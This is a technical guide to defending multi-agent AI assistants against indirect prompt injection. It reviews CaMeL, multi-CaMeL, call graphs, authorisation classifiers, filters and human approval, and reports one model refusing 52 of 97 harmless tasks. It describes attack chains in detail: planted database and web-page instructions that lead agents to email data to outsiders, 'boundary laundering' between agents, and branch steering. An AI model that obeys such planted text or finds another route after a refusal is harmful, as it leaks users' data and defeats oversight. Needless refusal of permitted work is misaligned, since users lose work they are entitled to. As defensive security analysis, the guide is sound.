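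A system is "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and enforces those policies on every tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no policies, which made being CaMeL-secure the same as having control-flow integrity. They reasoned that a system without control-flow integrity can't be CaMeL-secure under any policies, and that results with policies would depend on an arbitrary choice of policies.

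### Secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running CaMeL inside each agent isn't enough to protect the office assistant. Their example has the same three agents as OMNI-LEAK (an orchestrator, an SQL agent and a Notification agent), but the Notification agent can send Slack messages as well as emails. Each agent runs CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both its privileged and its quarantined model.

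The user asks the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to also send the applicants' data to ruth@email.com.

1. The orchestrator's privileged model writes a program with three steps: get the data from the SQL agent, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the Notification agent a message that contains the summary.
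2. The SQL agent's privileged model writes a program that fetches the table. The result includes the hostile instruction, but this model never reads the result.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model writes the summary, which still carries the instruction. The orchestrator's program inserts it after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack".
4. The Notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the hostile instruction. It writes a program that sends a Slack message to Julie and an email to Ruth.

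The first two agents followed the same plans they would have without the attack. The Notification agent also followed its plan, which it derived from an instruction it treated as trusted. Each agent therefore had control-flow integrity, but the system sent an email the user hadn't asked for.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes to another agent. Willison described this danger of chaining in 2023. Each agent kept untrusted text away from its own privileged model, but nothing kept it away from the next agent's.

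Protecting agents individually still helps when an attack has to hijack the agent that first reads the hostile text. For example, this protection stopped OMNI-LEAK in all five trials because the hostile text couldn't add a query for private data to the SQL agent's program.

### The proof and its main assumption

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that a tree of agents that call each other as tools lacks control-flow integrity if it has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data. This holds even if every agent in the tree has control-flow integrity.

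The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible. This "expressivity assumption" has two parts:

- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first one's result. The "tools" here can be other agents, and both can be the same one.

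The tree has at least two agents, so any agent with a tool that returns untrusted data must have a parent or a child.

If Aᵢ has a child Aⱼ, the second part of the assumption implies that some request makes Aᵢ call T and then send Aⱼ an instruction that depends on the result. Aⱼ derives its plan from that instruction, so the plan depends on untrusted data.

If Aᵢ has a parent Aⱼ, the first part provides an instruction q that makes Aᵢ call T and return the result. The second part provides a request that makes Aⱼ send q to Aᵢ, then call Aᵢ again with an instruction that depends on that result. Aᵢ's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data.

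The second case shows that this problem can arise with only one sub-agent. The office assistant calls its Calendar agent once to read Tuesday's event and again to book the follow-up. If the orchestrator copies the event's title into the second instruction, an outsider who wrote the title can give instructions to the Calendar agent's privileged model.

The proof shows that at least one request is vulnerable. It does not show that every request is vulnerable, or that an attack would work, because a model may read a hostile instruction and ignore it.

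The proof also works only if "depend" means that the tool's output can shape the wording of the instruction in ways the plan didn't fix. Suppose a program uses a tool's result to choose which of two prewritten messages to send a sub-agent. The instruction then depends on untrusted data in a weaker sense, but Peters-Gill and colleagues count this as a choice between planned branches, which leaves control-flow integrity intact.

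The result therefore doesn't apply to a system that never lets tool output shape a later instruction, but such a system is much less useful. The office assistant could still list Tuesday's meetings and fetch a file the user had named, but it couldn't tell the Drive agent which meeting's notes to find or give the Email agent the summary and the addresses. Messages written in advance would help with simple choices, but nobody can write out every possible summary.

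### How multi-CaMeL passes data between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose Multi-CaMeL as a remedy. It passes instructions and data to a sub-agent as separate arguments. The `message` is an instruction for the sub-agent's privileged model. The `variables` are named values that this model doesn't read, though its program can fetch them with the `get_variable` tool.

Here is the unsafe form of the office assistant's call to the Email agent:

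```python
email_agent(
    message=f"Email this summary of Tuesday's meeting to {participants}: {summary}"
)
```

Python replaces the names in braces with their values, so the Email agent's privileged model reads the summary and anything hostile it contains. The safe form is:

```python
email_agent(
    message="Send one email about Tuesday's meeting. The addresses are "
            "in 'recipients' and the text is in 'summary'.",
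    variables={"recipients": participants, "summary": summary},
)
```

The Email agent's privileged model can then write this program without seeing either value:

```python
send_email(
    recipients=get_variable("recipients"),
    subject="Summary of Tuesday's meeting",
    body=get_variable("summary"),
)
```

If the summary contains a hostile instruction, it goes out as part of the email's text, but it can't add a second email.

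The orchestrator's prompt instructs the model to use the two arguments this way, but the interpreter guarantees it by enforcing two rules. The `message` must not depend on the output of any tool, and values in `variables` must keep their provenance and capabilities when they pass between agents.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. Each sub-agent plans only from trusted text, so in principle one could replace every call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan and get a single plan for the whole system. The second rule lets the builder add policies. For example, the Email agent's interpreter can check that an address came from the calendar, even though the orchestrator passed it on.

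These rules make some delegation briefs vaguer. A good brief for the Drive agent names the meeting and its time, but it must use variables for those details if they come from the calendar. The Drive agent's privileged model must then plan a search for a title it can't read. The user's original request can stay in the `message`, including the condition that the contractor gets nothing until Priya approves it. But the Email agent's privileged model can't check whether the contractor's address is on the list, so its program or a policy has to do so.

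The guarantee covers only trees of agents that call each other as tools. It also holds only if each sub-agent starts each call with no memory of earlier ones, because a Calendar agent that remembered its first call could expose its privileged model to the results of that call. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave peer-to-peer systems and shared memory to future work.

#### Gaps in provenance tracking

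The guarantee also depends on an interpreter that tracks every dependency. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a rival system and reports three faults in the original CaMeL.

The first is that the interpreter can miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets `audience` to "everyone" and changes it to "staff only" if the notes mention a contractor. The interpreter marks `audience` as dependent on the notes only if the change happens. If it doesn't, the value still reveals that the notes didn't mention a contractor, yet the interpreter treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. In a program this simple, hostile notes could only affect which of two values written by the privileged model is used.

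CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of secret information, so enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this by not retrying failed programs.

The third fault could matter more. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string. The unsafe call above builds its message this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to the other two faults but not this one, so anyone who uses their code should test that the interpreter blocks the unsafe call.

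### Attack results on MultiAgentDojo

MultiAgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in four suites. Pairing every task with every goal in the same suite gives

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949

attacked instances. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of them on five models in three configurations: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With individual CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
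|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

About nine attacks succeeded against Individual CaMeL in 4,745 runs, all through boundary laundering. In one, the user asked the system to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. A hidden instruction on the sites told the assistant to send Alice a link. The orchestrator copied the website text into its message to the Slack agent, which then sent Alice the link. The final answer to the user mentioned the feedback but not the message to Alice.

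Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, as the theory predicts. But its measured advantage over individual CaMeL comes from those nine runs, all on two models from 2025. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 with either version, so for those models the argument for multi-CaMeL is its theoretical guarantee.

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove it is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed, and 949 failed attacks don't rule out a small success rate.

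*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people could revise their attacks after seeing how a model responded. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

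Those rates don't apply directly to the office assistant, because the competition predates GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and participants could see the conversation that led up to their attack, which real attackers usually can't. The competition still shows why a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined attacker.

#### Claude Fable 5's refusals

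Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 user tasks even when there was no attack. They suggest the model may be overcautious because it associates AgentDojo's environment with prompt injection. If so, it might refuse less often in a real office.

The number of refusals doesn't fit the reported 69.1% success rate without CaMeL, because a model that refused 52 tasks could complete at most 45, or 46%. The 52 may include every task that the model refused in at least one configuration, though the paper doesn't explain this. Refusals may also have lowered the model's attack success rate, since an agent that refuses a task usually won't carry out the attack either.

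### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in performance on legitimate tasks from MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. Another model judges the answers. The researchers excluded 29 of the 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist, leaving 112.

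The table shows the share of tasks completed. Most of the figures have a margin of error of between 6 and 10 percentage points.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
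| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the performance loss comes from using CaMeL at all. On AssetOpsBench, individual CaMeL reduced performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss modest, which is fair for that benchmark, but on MultiAgentDojo it averaged 8.7 points.

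For a builder who has no protection yet, the total drop in performance matters. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points on AssetOpsBench and about 21 on MultiAgentDojo, while Claude Fable 5 lost about 21 on AssetOpsBench. On the 45 MultiAgentDojo tasks that Claude Fable 5 didn't refuse, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. The strongest models generally lost less than the older ones, but 21 points is still a large loss.

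Most failures happened because the privileged model had to plan before it saw any results. For example, a CaMeL orchestrator can search the mailbox for missing notes only if its program already includes that step. Capable models write some of these fallback steps in advance. In one AssetOpsBench run, Claude Fable 5's program included a simpler second question for a sub-agent in case the first one failed.

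Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as data for a different period. The parent's program then used it without checking. The office assistant could likewise email notes from the wrong Tuesday. The program could have the quarantined model check the date first, though malicious text in the notes might influence the model's answer.

An agent can also complete a task badly. In a run published by Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-CaMeL protected the task about Dora's and Eve's websites. The attack failed and the messages were sent, but the orchestrator's privileged model had written the feedback into its program before either page loaded. The feedback, which praised Dora's "clean design", was therefore not based on the websites. The protocol didn't force this mistake, because the program could have asked the quarantined model to write comments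 on each page.

Other designs try to keep more flexibility. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes FIDES, which labels all data by confidentiality and integrity. If its first plan breaks a policy, FIDES tries another or stops, though the paper notes that how often it stops is unclear. The paper also describes ControlValve, which checks calls between agents against a list of permitted paths.

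### What untrusted data can still do

Untrusted data can still influence a multi-CaMeL system by choosing among the plan's branches or by corrupting the values that pass through them.

#### Choosing among planned branches

Suppose the user says, "If the notes say the budget was approved, invite the client to the follow-up. Otherwise, invite only the team." Anyone who can edit the notes can then decide whether the client gets an invitation, even though the system follows the user's plan either way.

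In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model has to prepare for screens it can't see, so its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. They were also open to an attack the paper calls branch steering. In one example, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website.

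Extra branches in a plan help an agent handle surprises, but they also give an attacker more actions to choose from. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any action. With policy checks off, attacks succeeded in two such runs. The system still met the definition of control-flow integrity, but the plan allowed so many actions that this gave almost no protection.

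#### Corrupting the values

The protected run with Dora's website shows the other problem. The system needed Dora's email address to invite her to Slack, and the quarantined model extracted it from her page. The same page contained a hostile instruction to invite someone called Fred. The model returned the right address, but if it had returned Fred's, the system could have invited him without departing from its plan.

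Data-flow policies can prevent this. In the office assistant, the Email agent's interpreter could use the provenance that multi-CaMeL preserves to enforce the fixed recipient list from the access table.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested no such policies, so their utility figures don't show how much these policies reduce task completion, and the reduction could be large. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed 66.7% without policies but 37.5% with them. They ran 16 tasks three times each, so both figures are imprecise, but completion also fell with a second model, from 70.8% to 37.5%. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file, need data flows that strict policies forbid.

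Their own system lets the privileged model approve specific flows while it writes the program, before it can see any outside data. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Because the user had authorised the agent to pay according to the file, only a judgement about its contents could have stopped the attack.

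*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate limits for each branch. Before the program runs, the paper's system, COBRA, sets which websites, tools and values each branch may use. Software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. In the office assistant, COBRA could let the branch for missing notes search the mailbox but not send email, even though another branch may send email.

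Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on their own benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an ordinary Dual LLM agent and never against COBRA, which kept 97% of that agent's performance on legitimate tasks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a harmful action breaks the limits in force. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but harmful actions may still be possible within them.

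An attacker may not need to break any limit to do harm. If hostile text in the notes makes the quarantined model write that the budget was approved when it wasn't, the email the user asked for will give the intended recipients a false summary. A policy could block all text that comes from the notes, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary.

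## Restricting agent calls and asking for approval

Some systems can't keep instructions and data fully apart. Multi-CaMeL reduces the number of legitimate tasks agents complete, and its guarantee covers only some kinds of systems. A builder who can't accept those limits can still restrict which agent calls may follow others, check actions before they run, and ask a person to approve the riskiest ones.

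### A graph of permitted calls

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a defence called ControlValve. It works in two stages:

1. Before the agents start, a model produces a graph of the agent calls the request may need. Each edge of the graph allows one call to follow another. The model also writes a rule for each edge.
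2. While the agents work, ordinary code checks every call against the graph and blocks any call that has no edge. If the edge exists, a model judges whether the call obeys the rule.

The graph check runs as code and always gives the same answer for the same call, so hostile text can't sway it. The rule check relies on a model's judgement, which wording can still influence.

If the user has already chosen a date for the follow-up, the graph for the office request could be:

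```
Start
  → Calendar agent (find the meeting)
  → Drive agent (get the notes)
  → Email agent (send the summary)
  → Calendar agent (book the follow-up)
  → End
```

The orchestrator makes all four calls, and the graph fixes their order. The rules might read:

| Edge leading to | Rule |
|---|---|
| Calendar agent (find) | Read the events of 6 October and change nothing |
| Drive agent | Find and return the notes of that meeting |
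| Email agent | Send one summary of those notes to the meeting's participants |
| Calendar agent (book) | Create one event for the same participants |

Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to collect other documents from the folder. The orchestrator follows the instruction and calls the Drive agent again. The code blocks the call because no edge leads from the Drive agent back to itself.

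The Calendar agent appears twice in the graph because a single Calendar node would create a loop, which a misled orchestrator could repeat to send a second email.

Now suppose a colleague has pasted the contractor's comments into notes that the contractor can't open. The comments contain a hidden instruction to include the salary figures from further down the page in the summary. The edge to the Email agent exists, the message goes only to participants, and the figures come from the notes. ControlValve could therefore allow the call, which would send the salaries to the contractor.

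A graph of agent calls also does not restrict what an agent does within a permitted call. An Email agent with all nine of its original tools could send two messages during one call, so the graph needs the access table's limits too.

ControlValve's main drawback is reduced flexibility. The graph has to include any fallback step in advance, as the branches of a CaMeL plan do, and each extra edge adds another route for hostile text. ControlValve should still be less restrictive than multi-CaMeL, because the orchestrator can read results and word its briefs to suit them. This also means that untrusted text can still reach the next agent as an instruction.

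*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a related defence, AuthGraph, that also examines the values in a call. Before seeing any untrusted data, a planner builds a graph of authorised actions from the user's request and the tool list. A second graph records how the agent reached each action. AuthGraph marks an important value, such as a recipient's address, as tainted if it came from an untrusted source. This could catch a stranger's address on a permitted edge. But the office assistant takes its legitimate addresses from a calendar that outsiders can write to, so the builder would have to decide which calendar fields to trust.

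### Checking calls against the user's goal

A goal-alignment check uses a model to judge whether a proposed call fits the user's request. LlamaFirewall, for example, checks that each call is "related to" the original objective and "likely to further" it. The ControlValve paper found that attacks can evade such checks even when advanced models perform them. It attributes this to brittle definitions of alignment and the checker's incomplete view of what led to the call.

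A stricter check is whether the user authorised the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier makes this check instead of a person. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches on the remote server. The deletion is related to the request, but the user may have meant only the local copies, so the classifier should block it.

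Auto mode checks an action as follows:

1. Software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, and edits inside the project folder.
2. A fast classifier answers yes or no for everything else, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the fast classifier objects, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding.
4. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

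The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool results because hostile text gets in through them.

Sub-agents complicate this because the orchestrator's brief takes the place of the user's message. A classifier that monitors only the Email agent would treat a brief to write to a stranger as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, and can compare it with the user's own words. It also checks the sub-agent's full history of actions before the result is returned. The first check can refuse the task, but the second only adds a warning.

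Anthropic published these results for the classifier:

| Version | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. The classifier's 17% miss rate on these actions is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

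*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions and 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it has since strengthened the classifier, and that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Miss rates this far apart suggest that results depend heavily on the test cases, so builders should test such a check on their own system's tasks.

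### Whether safety and usefulness conflict

The ControlValve paper also argues that the safety and usefulness of multi-agent systems "fundamentally conflict". A simple case supports this. Suppose the meeting notes say "Send Dana at the auditors a copy too." A colleague may have written that because Dana needs the summary, or an outsider may have written it to obtain one. If the checker sees the same words either way, it has to treat both cases alike. Let q be the probability that it allows the call. Then

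share of attacks missed + share of legitimate calls blocked = q + (1 − q) = 1.

A stricter checker misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's classifier can tell many cases apart, so its two error rates add up to far less than 1, but it still faces this trade-off. Its second pass blocks fewer harmless actions and misses more dangerous ones.

More information would solve this problem. Software could look up who wrote the line about Dana, or the user could fix the list of recipients in advance. The office request requires no other recipients, so the list adds safety with almost no loss of usefulness.

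Explicit rules also help models decide when to ask for approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models act and when they check with the user first. Three models given written rules scored between 97.3% and 100% in balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of answer equal weight. Their decisions matched people's much less closely when the instructions left room for interpretation.

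Villa and colleagues might seem to contradict the claimed conflict. They treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two conditions, φ₁ and φ₂, and require both:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

The paper proves that designers can work on the conditions separately and then combine the results. But this doesn't guarantee that a system can satisfy both, and the paper says the two goals can work against each other.

"Fundamentally" therefore seems too strong for the office request, where the user can name the permitted actions and recipients beforehand. It fits better when the user asks an agent to handle whatever is in the inbox, because the agent then has to take some instructions from strangers.

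### Filtering what agents read

An input filter, such as Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard 2, checks each tool result before it reaches the agent. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which software replaces the whole result with a short notice if its safety score is below 0.5. If this happened to the meeting notes, the assistant would have nothing to summarise.

Filters are easy to add because they need no change to the agent or its model. However, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that detectors at their default settings raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool results. If the office request involves five results and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

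1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A setting that limits false alarms to 1% of results reduces this to about 5%, but it let almost every injected result through.

Some products use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect prompt injections. Their published scores can be misleading because a probe could do well by learning when injections tend to arrive. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that statistics about the conversation alone, mostly the position in it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with standard training also flagged most of the harmless cases that resembled attacks.

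*ToolFence* (2026) points out that hostile and legitimate text can be mixed, so a strict filter discards useful content and a lenient one lets the attack through. Auto mode's input probe keeps the text and adds a warning to the agent's context. This seems better for meeting notes with one suspicious sentence, since the agent can still use the notes after a false alarm, but the protection depends on the agent acting on the warning.

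### Training models to resist injection

Developers can also train a model to prioritize the user's instructions over those it finds in data. The table shows results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
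|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The number of attempts matters because anyone who can email the user can keep trying. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time, which is more than the 20.0% in the table. Sol therefore probably resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them.

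Terra and Luna are less capable than Sol and easier to attack, which is another reason not to use a cheaper model for the Drive agent.

Scores for direct attacks through the chat are a poor guide to the office assistant's risk, because attacks on it would arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often against those arriving through tools and outside content.

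Safeguards around a model can stop many of the attacks that the model itself fails to resist. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, they cut successful attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about 70%. Against three recent Claude models, the average success rate was 0.09% without auto mode and zero with it. However, the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better.

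### Which actions need a person's approval

*DelegationBench* varies four features of an action: whether the user asked for it, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, and who will see the result. The same features can help a builder decide when an agent should ask for approval.

| Action | Ask a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Tuesday's event | No | It changes nothing |
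| Email the summary to colleagues who attended | No | The user asked for it, and software limits the recipients |
| Email the summary to the contractor | Yes | It leaves the company, and nobody can take it back |
| Move a file to the trash | Only if the user didn't request it | The user can restore it |
| Delete a file permanently | Yes | Nobody can restore it |
| Pay for a meeting room | Yes | It spends money and may commit the company |

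Ordinary software should enforce these rules, because a model might not stop to ask for approval. All ten models that Pochampally tested asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

The models' judgements changed little when other people would see the result. How often they chose to act shifted by between −16.7 and +1.7 percentage points. A builder therefore can't count on a model to be more careful with an email than with a private draft.

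### What the person needs to see

Approval is useful only if the person can tell what the approved action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

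*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common approval prompts, which show a raw command on one line, give the least information. Previews of changes and summaries of plans are more informative but rarer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

For the contractor's copy, a good prompt might read:

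> Send this summary outside the company?
>
> Recipient: Sam Reed, contractor.
>
> Text: [the complete email]
>
> Source: "Budget review notes", last edited by Sam Reed yesterday.
>
> You are seeing this because you said Priya must approve this copy, and there is no record of her approval.
>
> This email can't be recalled once sent.

The source line is there because a person can't judge the summary properly without knowing that an outsider edited the notes.

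Each approval prompt should ask one question. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but worked much less reliably when a question also asked for missing information. If the assistant asks "Which of the two meetings did you mean, and shall I send the summary?", a "yes" leaves it unclear which meeting the user meant.

After approval, the software should send exactly the text that the person saw, to the recipients they saw, and ask again if either changes. A refusal must also block other ways of taking the same action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. If the user refuses to let the assistant email the summary to the contractor, the assistant shouldn't be able to send it in a calendar invitation instead.

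### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

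The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.

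Independent surveys also find that users approve actions without paying close attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that three read prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

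#### Standing rules and fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied tasks closer to those of the office assistant. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that handled email, travel and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Method | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
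|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and when asked, they approved 66.8% of the excess actions. People who had to approve every action approved only 40.3%. Part of this gap may arise because participants who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, so the more permissive participants answered them. But setting rules also allowed more excess actions overall, which this difference in who answered doesn't explain.

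People caught far more unwanted actions in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. The studies differ in many ways, but Yan's had few prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third concerned an unwanted action. A dangerous command is probably much easier to miss when it appears rarely, among dozens of routine ones.

Asking people to approve a plan may also hold their attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. A plan can't show what an agent will find later, so the contractor's email would still need its own approval, but the office request could be handled with two approvals in total.

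### Safe steps that combine into a leak

A system can leak data even when each check on an individual action gives a reasonable result. In July 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee described this problem in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* outlines the general pattern. An agent reads a stranger's bug report and takes commands from it. The software approves the commands because they look safe, and a later step publishes the output by default, which can expose secrets.

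Meged demonstrated the problem on the vendors' own code repositories, where Anthropic's system leaked secrets. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three vendors released mitigations. According to Meged, each of Anthropic's patches fixed the specific fault he had reported, but he kept finding new ways to exploit the same weakness.

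He advises checking trust again wherever a later step uses an agent's output. In the office assistant, reading the notes is harmless and booking a follow-up is routine, but together they send private text to everyone invited if the orchestrator pastes the notes into the invitation's description. Software should therefore inspect the final description and the list of invitees just before the invitation goes out. ControlValve's rules could miss this leak if each rule checks only its own call.

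### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of permitted calls | Calls to agents outside the planned order | Harmful content in a permitted call | Blocks useful steps that nobody planned for; needs a model to write the graph and judge the rules |
| Authorisation check before each action | Many actions the user didn't ask for | Actions that seem to have the user's consent; actions outside its scope | Extra model calls and some false alarms |
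| Input filter | Some recognisable injections | Almost all injections, if false alarms must stay at 1% | Lost or flagged content; a check on every tool result |
| Model trained to resist injection | Most known attacks, with the best models | New or repeated attacks that find a weakness | Limits the choice of model, especially cheaper ones |
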